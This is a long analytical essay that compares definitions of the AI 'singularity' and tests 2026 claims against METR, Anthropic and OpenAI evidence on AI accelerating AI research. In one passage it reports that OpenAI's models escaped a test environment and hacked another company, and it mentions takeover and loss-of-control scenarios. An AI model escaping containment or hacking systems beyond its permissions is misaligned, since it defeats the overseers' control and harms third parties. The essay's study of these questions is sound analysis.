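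Hanson argued that a group of tools sometimes improve one another especially quickly, but that these bursts usually run out. He thought at most three in human history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. A company that planned to outgrow the rest of the world with its own set of tools would be betting on another burst of that size, and on keeping it within the company.

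Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that intelligence differs from other tools because an AI that can redesign its own mind doesn't have to buy most of its improvements from others, so its progress is less tied to theirs. He later came to think that ordinary improvements by human engineers might produce leaps big enough for a sudden takeoff before self-improvement began. Either a sudden takeoff or recursive self-improvement could therefore happen without the other. Christiano, for example, thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely" but still predicts a slow takeoff.

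To settle this dispute, you would have to measure how far the leading project was ahead of the others and how quickly its lead grew. Yudkowsky would be right if one project went from being slightly ahead to being more capable than all the others together within weeks, and Hanson would be right if thousands of companies sped up together. Hanson would still call that shared speedup a singularity because of its effect on growth.

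### Christiano's test

People often describe takeoff by how long it lasts. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. But it is usually unclear when to start and stop measuring.

Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds defined a takeoff as slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in arguing for a gradual takeoff, though Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

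The four-year period must end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff would meet the definition, because output that doubles in one year also at least doubles over any four years that include it, unless it falls during the other three.

A takeoff that counts as "slow" by this test would still be fast. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, far faster than the world economy ever has. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but very steep. The researcher Tom Davidson predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

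AI can also develop smoothly and still fail the test. According to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, this is because AI might grow quickly for years while still too small a part of the economy to matter. For example, AI might produce 0.1% of world output and grow tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%.

| Year | AI | Everything else | Total | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
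| 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.16 | 12% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.09 | 2.09 | 80% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.12 | 11.12 | 432% |

The first one-year doubling of total output begins shortly after year 2. Output has grown by only about a quarter over the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI has grown at a constant rate throughout.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection, recorded in his discussions with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), was that he expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. He thought regulation and slow institutions would keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. For example, people could already design a vaccine in a day by 2021, and faster design would save little time because most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. But a powerful enough AI could get around these obstacles.

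Christiano mainly argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which should have nearly as much effect. Yudkowsky replied that something with 95% of the technology often has much less than 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees, for example, have brains very like ours but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful and so should find the valuable intermediate steps. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to doubt that evolution was a good guide, but not as evidence that progress would be smooth.

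Yudkowsky is right that a small technical difference can have a huge effect, but his examples don't show how often this happens with a technology that many companies are competing to sell. The test depends heavily on how long useful but limited AI has to spread before superintelligence arrives. Someone who comes to expect superintelligence sooner may therefore have to switch from predicting a "slow" takeoff to predicting a "fast" one, even if their view on whether progress is smooth hasn't changed. The test also couldn't be applied if Yudkowsky's scenario came true, because nobody would be left to measure output.

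Someone who uses "singularity" in Hanson's sense would probably apply it to either kind of takeoff, since output ends up doubling within a year in both. Passing the test means only that there was some warning in the economic statistics.

### Critch's tech company singularity

The AI researcher Andrew Critch defines a "tech company singularity" as a technology company's transition to being "fully general". A company is fully general if it could become a world leader in essentially any industry with about a year of effort, provided that its board and chief executive chose to. In July 2021 Critch predicted that a tech company singularity would occur between 2030 and 2035, and in April 2022 he revised this to between 2027 and 2033.

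Critch contrasts a "tech company singularity", in which a company becomes fully general, with an "AI singularity", the transition from narrow AI to AGI. He thinks either might come first. A company might become fully general by combining many specialised AI systems with human staff. Or someone might build AGI that no company could control, so it would not make any company more capable. Critch hoped that regulators and investors could use the concept of a tech company singularity to steer companies towards useful, controllable products and away from autonomous agents.

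His definition is about ability, so a company that could take over any industry still counts if it takes over none, perhaps to avoid attention from regulators. This makes sense for his purpose, because the company would have the power whether or not it used it. But it makes the event hard to observe. If a company entered ten unrelated industries and led each of them within a year, that would be good evidence of the ability, but a company that stayed in one industry might or might not have it. Good would not recognise this as his intelligence explosion unless machines were also designing better machines.

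### Years of progress in months

Recent forecasts of an intelligence explosion often measure it in years of AI progress at the recent pace, a unit that is easier to picture. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates how much progress would follow once AI could fully automate AI research.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits into a year | Chance that it fits into four months |
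|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

The simulations hold computing power constant, so all progress must come from better software. Software is counted as about half of recent progress, so matching three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software progress. The forecast includes a warning not to trust its exact numbers, and a more confident claim that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

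This is close to what many people now mean by "singularity". The table lists the speed-up Altman describes, a decade of research in a year, at about 20%. Good and Chalmers would also ask whether AI had caused the speed-up.

The unit makes some disagreements obvious. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, published in 2025 and since superseded, gave its last milestone a research multiplier of 2,000. At that speed, a year of progress by human researchers would take less than five hours. The gap between 2,000 and 30 is partly a difference in definition, because 2,000 is the speed at a milestone and 30 is an average over a whole year. Even so, a speed of 2,000 could last only about five days before it pushed the year's average above 30.

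A year of progress also has to mean the same amount throughout. If the pace doubles before full automation arrives, three years of progress at the old pace equals only a year and a half at the new one. Forecasters who update their baseline as progress speeds up will make the same explosion look smaller.

### One curve under every definition

Suppose world output doubles in 16 years, then in 8, 4, 2 and 1, then in six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to 32 years. If output starts at 1, a smooth curve through these points is 32/(32 − t), where t is the number of years since the start.

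| Year | Output | Time the next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 years |
| 16 | 2 | 8 years |
| 24 | 4 | 4 years |
| 28 | 8 | 2 years |
| 30 | 16 | 1 year |
| 31 | 32 | 6 months |
| 31.5 | 64 | 3 months |

At the start, output grows by about 3% a year, so nobody would notice anything unusual. The definitions give these results:

| Definition | Result | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of progress in one | Yes, if AI capability follows the same curve | 22 |
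| Christiano's test | Slow takeoff, because a four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins | 28 |
| Ten years of progress in one | Yes, on the same assumption | 29 |
| Hanson's growth modes | Growth becomes 60 to 250 times as fast as at the start, but never settles at a new steady rate | 31.5 to 31.9 |
| Finite-time singularity | Yes | 32 |
| Discontinuity | No, because output passes through every level on the way up | – |
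| Local or widespread takeoff | Unknown | – |
| Critch's tech company singularity | Unknown | – |

The dates for compressed progress come from treating the first year's pace as normal. At that pace, output grows about 10% in three years. On the curve, output first grows that much in a single year at around year 22, when it is only about three times its starting level.

The two unknowns are there because total output doesn't show who produces it. Output reaches 32 in year 31 but would have reached only about 2.6 at its original growth rate, so some new source accounts for roughly 92% of the total. The curve would be the same whether that source was one company's AI or thousands of competing companies. In the first case, Yudkowsky was right about who would pull ahead, and the company is probably fully general in Critch's sense. In the second, Hanson was right, and there may be no fully general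 company.

A takeoff can be slow, smooth and infinite at the same time because these are different properties. Speed is how much a quantity grows over a given period, and continuity is whether it skips any levels. Infinity depends on whether endlessly many doublings fit in before some date, which is Ord's blow-up condition in another form. Small changes to the example can alter one property without altering the others.

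| Curve | Very fast within a lifetime? | Any jump? | Infinite at some date? | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The curve above | Yes | No | Yes | Slow |
| The same, but no doubling takes less than a year | Yes | No | No | Slow |
| Steady 3% growth, with one tenfold rise overnight | For one night | Yes | No | Fast |
| Doublings that take 1,600 years, then 800, 400 and so on | Not for the first 3,100 years | No | Yes, after 3,200 years | Slow |

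A curve that reaches infinity must eventually grow very fast, but the last one in the table grows slowly for more than 3,000 years first. The first two curves are identical until year 31, and the result of Christiano's test is settled by then, so it can't be evidence for or against a finite-time singularity.

If the curve began in 2026, it would show three years of progress in a single year by 2048, complete a four-year doubling in 2054 and a one-year doubling in 2057, and reach infinity in 2058. Someone who expected this future could honestly give any of those dates for "the singularity".

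### How the date moves with the definition

Real forecasts also depend on how the question is posed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition of AGI. Respondents also gave very different answers when asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year instead of the year for a given probability.

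The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, now uses more concrete milestones. An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In its comparisons, the group uses "AGI" to mean a "top-expert-dominating" AI, one at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

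*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a simple calculation for the first milestone. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the extra speed (the multiple minus one) was doubling every five months. He set the threshold for an Automated Coder at 20 times normal speed. The extra speed has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from mid-2026. In the group's full model, the threshold is 32 times, which would take 25 months.

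So moving the threshold by more than half changes the date by only four months, because the curve is steep. Choosing a different kind of milestone matters much more. The group's forecasts for the time between an Automated Coder and an AI that dominates top experts allow for anything from less than six months to more than five years. Brendan, one of the forecasters, thinks the longest gaps would become quite unlikely if the model included AI's help with designing and making chips. The model now includes the time it takes to train new systems, which has reduced its estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

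Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) gives a probability of just under 30% that AI will have fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 is for a less demanding milestone, when a company could stop needing human programmers but might still rely on people to decide which experiments are worth running. Some of the difference between the forecasts must come from these definitions, and you can't tell how much unless the same forecaster answers both questions.

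A forecast can't be tested without a criterion for whether it came true. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first gave the phrase a testable definition, then estimated a chance of about 6% that the prediction would come true under that definition.

Precise milestones don't remove every ambiguity. In 2026 the AI Futures Project decided to base all its dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, after finding that its members had been making different assumptions. If governments slow AI down, an Automated Coder could therefore arrive years after Kokotajlo's median date without showing that his forecast was wrong.

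## Has it begun? The claims of 2026 tested against each meaning

In 2026 several heads of AI companies said that the singularity was close or had already begun. Whether they were right depends on what they meant by the word, and none of them defined it.

### Who said what

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was the most cautious. On 20 May he said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity", and Shivam reports that he described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July. Three days later the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Altman said much the same. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as adding that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way". OpenAI had disclosed a few days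 earlier that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, so the press covered the two stories together.

ABC News took Altman to mean that AI had reached the threshold where it can improve itself. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connected the remark with Altman's 2025 essay, in which the change begins while people are still in control and daily life feels normal. If AI cannot yet improve itself, Altman's claim is false on ABC's reading but could still be true in the sense of his essay.

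Most of the experts whom journalists asked to respond to Altman disagreed with him, for various reasons. In the table, Shivam is the source for Russell, Yampolskiy, Agrawal, Bostrom and Barrat, and Quiroz-Gutierrez is the source for Jackson. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter made their case in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026).

| Who | Has it begun? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
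| Stuart Russell, computer scientist | No | By Altman's own forecast, AI would not do a large share of research at OpenAI until March 2028 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | No | "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity" |
| Ajay Agrawal, economist | Sceptical | AI systems "do not want anything" |
| Brian Jackson, technology analyst | No | AI has not set its own goals or become able to sustain itself |
| Riemer and Peter | No | A model cannot change itself while running, and human and machine intelligence are not on one scale |
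| Marcus | No | AI fails every definition he considered |
| Nick Bostrom | Perhaps impossible to tell | AI shows the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but does not keep learning |
| James Barrat | Yes | AI has already "slipped from our control" |

*SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports a more useful disagreement between two South African experts, Sidley and Rosman. They accepted the same test, but only Sidley agreed with Altman that AI had passed it.

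Several of the replies are about goals, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require a machine with goals of its own. Good's argument works just as well if people tell the machine to design a better one, and his hope that the machine would be docile suggests he preferred that people direct it. Agrawal and Jackson may be right about what AI lacks, but that is no reason to think AI research won't lead to an intelligence explosion.

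Barrat and Marcus disagree about control, which is a separate question from growth. Marcus thinks people can still switch these systems off, and that greed is the main reason they don't. He also points to companies that are quietly rehiring staff. The rehiring is some evidence about how well AI replaces ordinary workers, but little evidence about whether it speeds up AI research.

In July, Marcus also considered ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and judged that current AI could do at most two. AI has since produced a run of major results in mathematics, but his general point that a superintelligence would have to be good at nearly everything still holds.

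### Does a model have to change itself?

Riemer and Peter gave the most specific argument that AI cannot improve itself. Training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. These weights don't change while people use the model, so the model that hacked Hugging Face learned nothing from the hack. Making a smarter model takes another training run, with new data that people have selected, tens of thousands of chips and a lot of energy. Riemer and Peter accept that models generate training data, adjust prompts and write code for the software around them, but say that people start each of these processes.

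This is a fair description of how companies build AI, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. In Good's argument and in Chalmers's chain, each machine designs the next one, so no machine has to change itself. In Ord's account, capability also rises between rounds, from 1 to 2 to 6 to 42, and stays fixed within each one. Fixed weights do limit how short a round can be, because the next model can't help until somebody has trained it. That makes them a good objection to a finite-time singularity.

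The role of people is a better objection, but its strength depends on what they do. Suppose building a new model takes 60 days. If a person only has to approve the start of training, which takes an hour, the loop can become hundreds of times as fast before that hour matters much. But if 30 of the 60 days are work only people can do, the loop can at most double in speed, however good AI gets at the rest. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research in 2026. According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, METR found that AI could not yet make substantial, fully autonomous contributions to the most important phases of training.

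Much of this dispute is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. Riemer and Peter are right that the first isn't happening, but AI is clearly accelerating AI development, and the open question is by how much.

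Bostrom makes a similar point about learning. In an interview quoted by The Week, he compared current AI to a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This limitation makes current AI less useful for long research projects, but its successors can still be better.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI's ability to work alone. METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

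METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models have since reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At the old pace, they would have reached about seven hours.

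The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but one plausible kind of error could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also affect the doubling time. The figures for single models are especially rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) noted that METR's range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

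A bigger problem is that the tasks are unlike much real research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained, so a new hire could finish a two-hour task in two hours. A computer can also check the answers to most of them, and companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other abilities might not have accelerated as much.

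METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, but started further behind on them.

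OpenAI's records of its own research show how large the difference is. OpenAI estimated how often its agents could finish a research task alone.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents were therefore succeeding half the time on tasks of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like these to argue that the famous forecasts badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

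Naam is right about the level, but the pace is less clear. In both March and October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 10 or 11 percentage points, and between those months the rates rose by 22 or 23. The improvement therefore equals roughly two doublings of task length in seven months, close to METR's pace. Naam looks instead at tasks that the agents complete 80% of the time, and finds much slower growth since June. Both findings could be true if agents are getting better at difficult tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones.

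### The record of pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The last column of the table converts the loss into the probability a model typically gave the correct token, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms.

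| Model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. This is surprising because each further reduction normally takes a much larger increase in computing power, so the decline should slow down.

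The factor of seven probably exaggerates how much AI progress in general has sped up. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved enormously over that period, but the loss fell slowly partly because most of the improvement came from later training and reasoning, which this measure leaves out. Ord also worries that the shape of the graph may come from a change in how OpenAI measured the loss, though Zvi doubts it.

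More importantly, a faster fall in the loss does not show that AI caused the acceleration. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. But he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, and thinks it could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He bases this on mathematics, where solutions to open problems started to appear one after another when OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, so advances there might come more slowly. Still, researchers in the field have often overlooked simple ideas for years, and AI might find them.

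### Which parts of research can AI do?

AI does some parts of AI research much better than others. OpenAI estimated that its agents, working alone, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Anthropic has reported more impressive results. Shivam writes that its Mythos Preview model sped up training code about 52-fold on average in a test, compared with about fourfold for a skilled person. Faster code lets the same chips run more experiments, which partly answers the objection that AI researchers would run out of computing power. But faster code also speeds up the largest training runs, so it doesn't help if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to those runs.

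In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap on a safety research problem. Two people had earlier closed 23% of it in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents had a clear target.

Anthropic itself said that large gaps remained in its models' judgement about which goals to pursue, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". The useless tests that models designed for METR also suggest such gaps. AI can sometimes beat people at solving a research problem that somebody has already defined, but in 2026 people still had to decide which problems were worth solving.

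### Two years of progress in one

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the most direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a combined index of benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes three models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could explain their progress as a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

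METR is confident that Anthropic did not get this speed-up by increasing its training compute faster than before. Hiring, new data or a breakthrough might have started it, but METR does not think these can explain why it lasted. METR's best guess, which Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

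Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but progress at the company had only about doubled. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and the model was new, but both figures could be right. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the other 45% takes as long as ever, the whole process is only twice as fast. Progress should become much faster if the remaining work soon speeds up as well, but not if that work depends on chips or human judgement.

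METR's finding does not show that an intelligence explosion has begun. An explosion would require AI to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs, and Anthropic's computing power was still growing, though no faster than before. AI might also have doubled the pace once, as a better microscope might in biology, without causing further acceleration. METR thought that AI's contribution was increasing over time and saw no significant bottlenecks ahead, as you would expect near the start of an explosion, but one year of data is too little to tell.

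By a measure that forecasters often use, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. That is less than the three years that some forecasters have used as a milestone, and far less than the ten that Altman described.

### No finite run of data can show infinity

None of this evidence could establish a finite-time singularity, even if the measurements were perfect. METR's 27-hour horizon has a doubling time of 3.6 months. If every doubling continues to take 3.6 months, the horizon will always be finite, but if the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the horizon will become infinite after 36 months.

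| Months from now | Steady doubling | Doublings that shrink by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 12 | 270 hours | 390 hours |
| 24 | 2,700 hours | 37,000 hours |
| 36 | 28,000 hours | infinite |

After a year the curves differ by a factor of about 1.4, much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates for some individual models. After two years they would be easy to tell apart, but the faster one might still not be heading for infinity, because its doubling time might have a minimum, as in Solomonoff's example. If that minimum were one month, growth would match the faster curve for almost 27 months, until the horizon was more than a century of full-time work.

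The gaps between new models illustrate the same problem. Shivam reports that Anthropic took 444 days to get from one leading model to the next, then 186, and then 73. Each gap was about 40% as long as the one before. Had this continued, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within about another seven weeks. Instead, the gaps in 2026 averaged around 60 days. A release isn't quite a round of self-improvement, since companies decide when to publish and what to call a new model. But the gaps levelled off as they would in a self-improvement loop whose rounds had a minimum length.

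### Have informed forecasts failed?

If people had reached a prediction horizon, their forecasts would be no better than chance. A forecaster who had extended METR's seven-month trend from March 2025 would have expected a time horizon of about seven hours in November 2026. The best models reached 27 hours, about 13 months ahead of the trend. The error was large, partly because METR changed its tasks, but the forecast was far better than a guess made without knowing the trend.

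Some experts also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. According to Zvi, who was not surprised himself, METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, has been wrong in both directions. Zvi writes that the speed-up came several months earlier than it predicted, but Naam finds that the tasks OpenAI's agents can complete are much shorter than it predicted. Errors of this size are common in forecasts of a fast-moving technology.

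Forecasts of particular abilities have done worse. OpenAI can describe fairly precisely how its loss has changed, but Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He expects new ones at a loss of around 0.7 but says he doesn't know what they will be. The people building the systems may already be close to their prediction horizon for which abilities will appear. They can still predict many other things, so this is much weaker than Vinge's opaque wall.

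### The economy

Under the definitions based on economic growth, a singularity would show up in world output. Marcus points out that AI has not brought the age of abundance that Musk and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis expect from it. ABC News reports that the economy's growth increasingly depends on massive spending on AI. But that spending shows how much companies are investing in AI, not how much more everyone else can produce with it.

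By Christiano's test, even a slow takeoff requires the world economy to grow faster than it ever has, and Hanson's next growth mode would be faster still. Growth had reached neither rate by late 2026.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the economy. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. The growth may therefore not be super-exponential, although it looks that way. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and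 6.9-fold in the third. Neither company's growth has accelerated, and their combined revenue can never grow more than tenfold in a year.

But today's ordinary economic growth is weak evidence about the future, because even an AI sector that grows tenfold every year barely affects total output while it is small.

### The verdicts

| Meaning | Test | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
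| Intelligence explosion | AI accelerates AI progress without growth in staff, computing power or other inputs | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI, but with inputs still growing | Not shown, though a partial loop is running |
| Superhuman intelligence, Vinge's cause of the singularity | AI far surpasses the best people in nearly all intellectual work | Ahead of skilled people on some research tasks, behind on some that depend on judgement | No |
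| Finite-time singularity | Rounds of improvement shrink so fast that their total length is finite, while capability has no upper bound | Gaps between Anthropic's models shrank, then levelled off at about 60 days | Not shown, and no finite run of data could show it |
| Prediction horizon | Informed forecasts are no better than chance | Trends still useful a year or two ahead, new abilities often a surprise | No for trends, perhaps for some abilities |
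| Accelerating change | Progress keeps speeding up | METR's doubling time fell from about 7 months to 3.6 | Yes for AI, but the long acceleration did not begin in 2026 |
| Economic takeoff | World output doubles within four years, or far faster on Hanson's definition | Very fast growth in AI companies' revenue, but not in the economy as a whole | No |
| Compressed progress | Three or ten years of progress in one | About two years in one at Anthropic | Not yet |

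Altman's claim is most defensible if he meant that AI progress has sped up and that AI is helping. He would then not be disagreeing with Yampolskiy, who accepts that progress is rapid and denies only that this is enough for a singularity. Russell's objection would also lose its force, because a process can begin well before AI does a significant fraction of the research. But if Altman meant that superhuman machines were already improving themselves, Russell is right, and Altman's own date of March 2028 is good evidence against him. Hassabis claimed much less with "foothills", which even Marcus called safer.

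Most of the disagreement over whether models can improve themselves also disappears once people specify whether they mean one model rewriting its own weights or each model helping to build the next. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, according to Shivam, and The Week reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". The two statements are also consistent if AGI means matching people and the singularity means rapidly surpassing them.

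Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the word in the same way. OpenAI attributes the faster fall in its loss mostly to people and computing power, while METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI. Both could be right, since they studied different companies and used different measures, but their explanations lead to different forecasts. If people and chips caused most of the acceleration, it will slow when companies can no longer increase their spending by so much each year. If AI caused most of it, it could continue on a fixed budget.

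The other large factual dispute is whether success on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to research that depends on judgement. Marcus doubts that anything worth calling a singularity will happen this decade, whereas Pachocki thinks an avalanche of discoveries is conceivable in 2027. METR could check this by continuing to ask new models to design tests of AI. If its staff started to find most of the designs useful, Marcus could no longer base his doubt on the claim that this success won't carry over.
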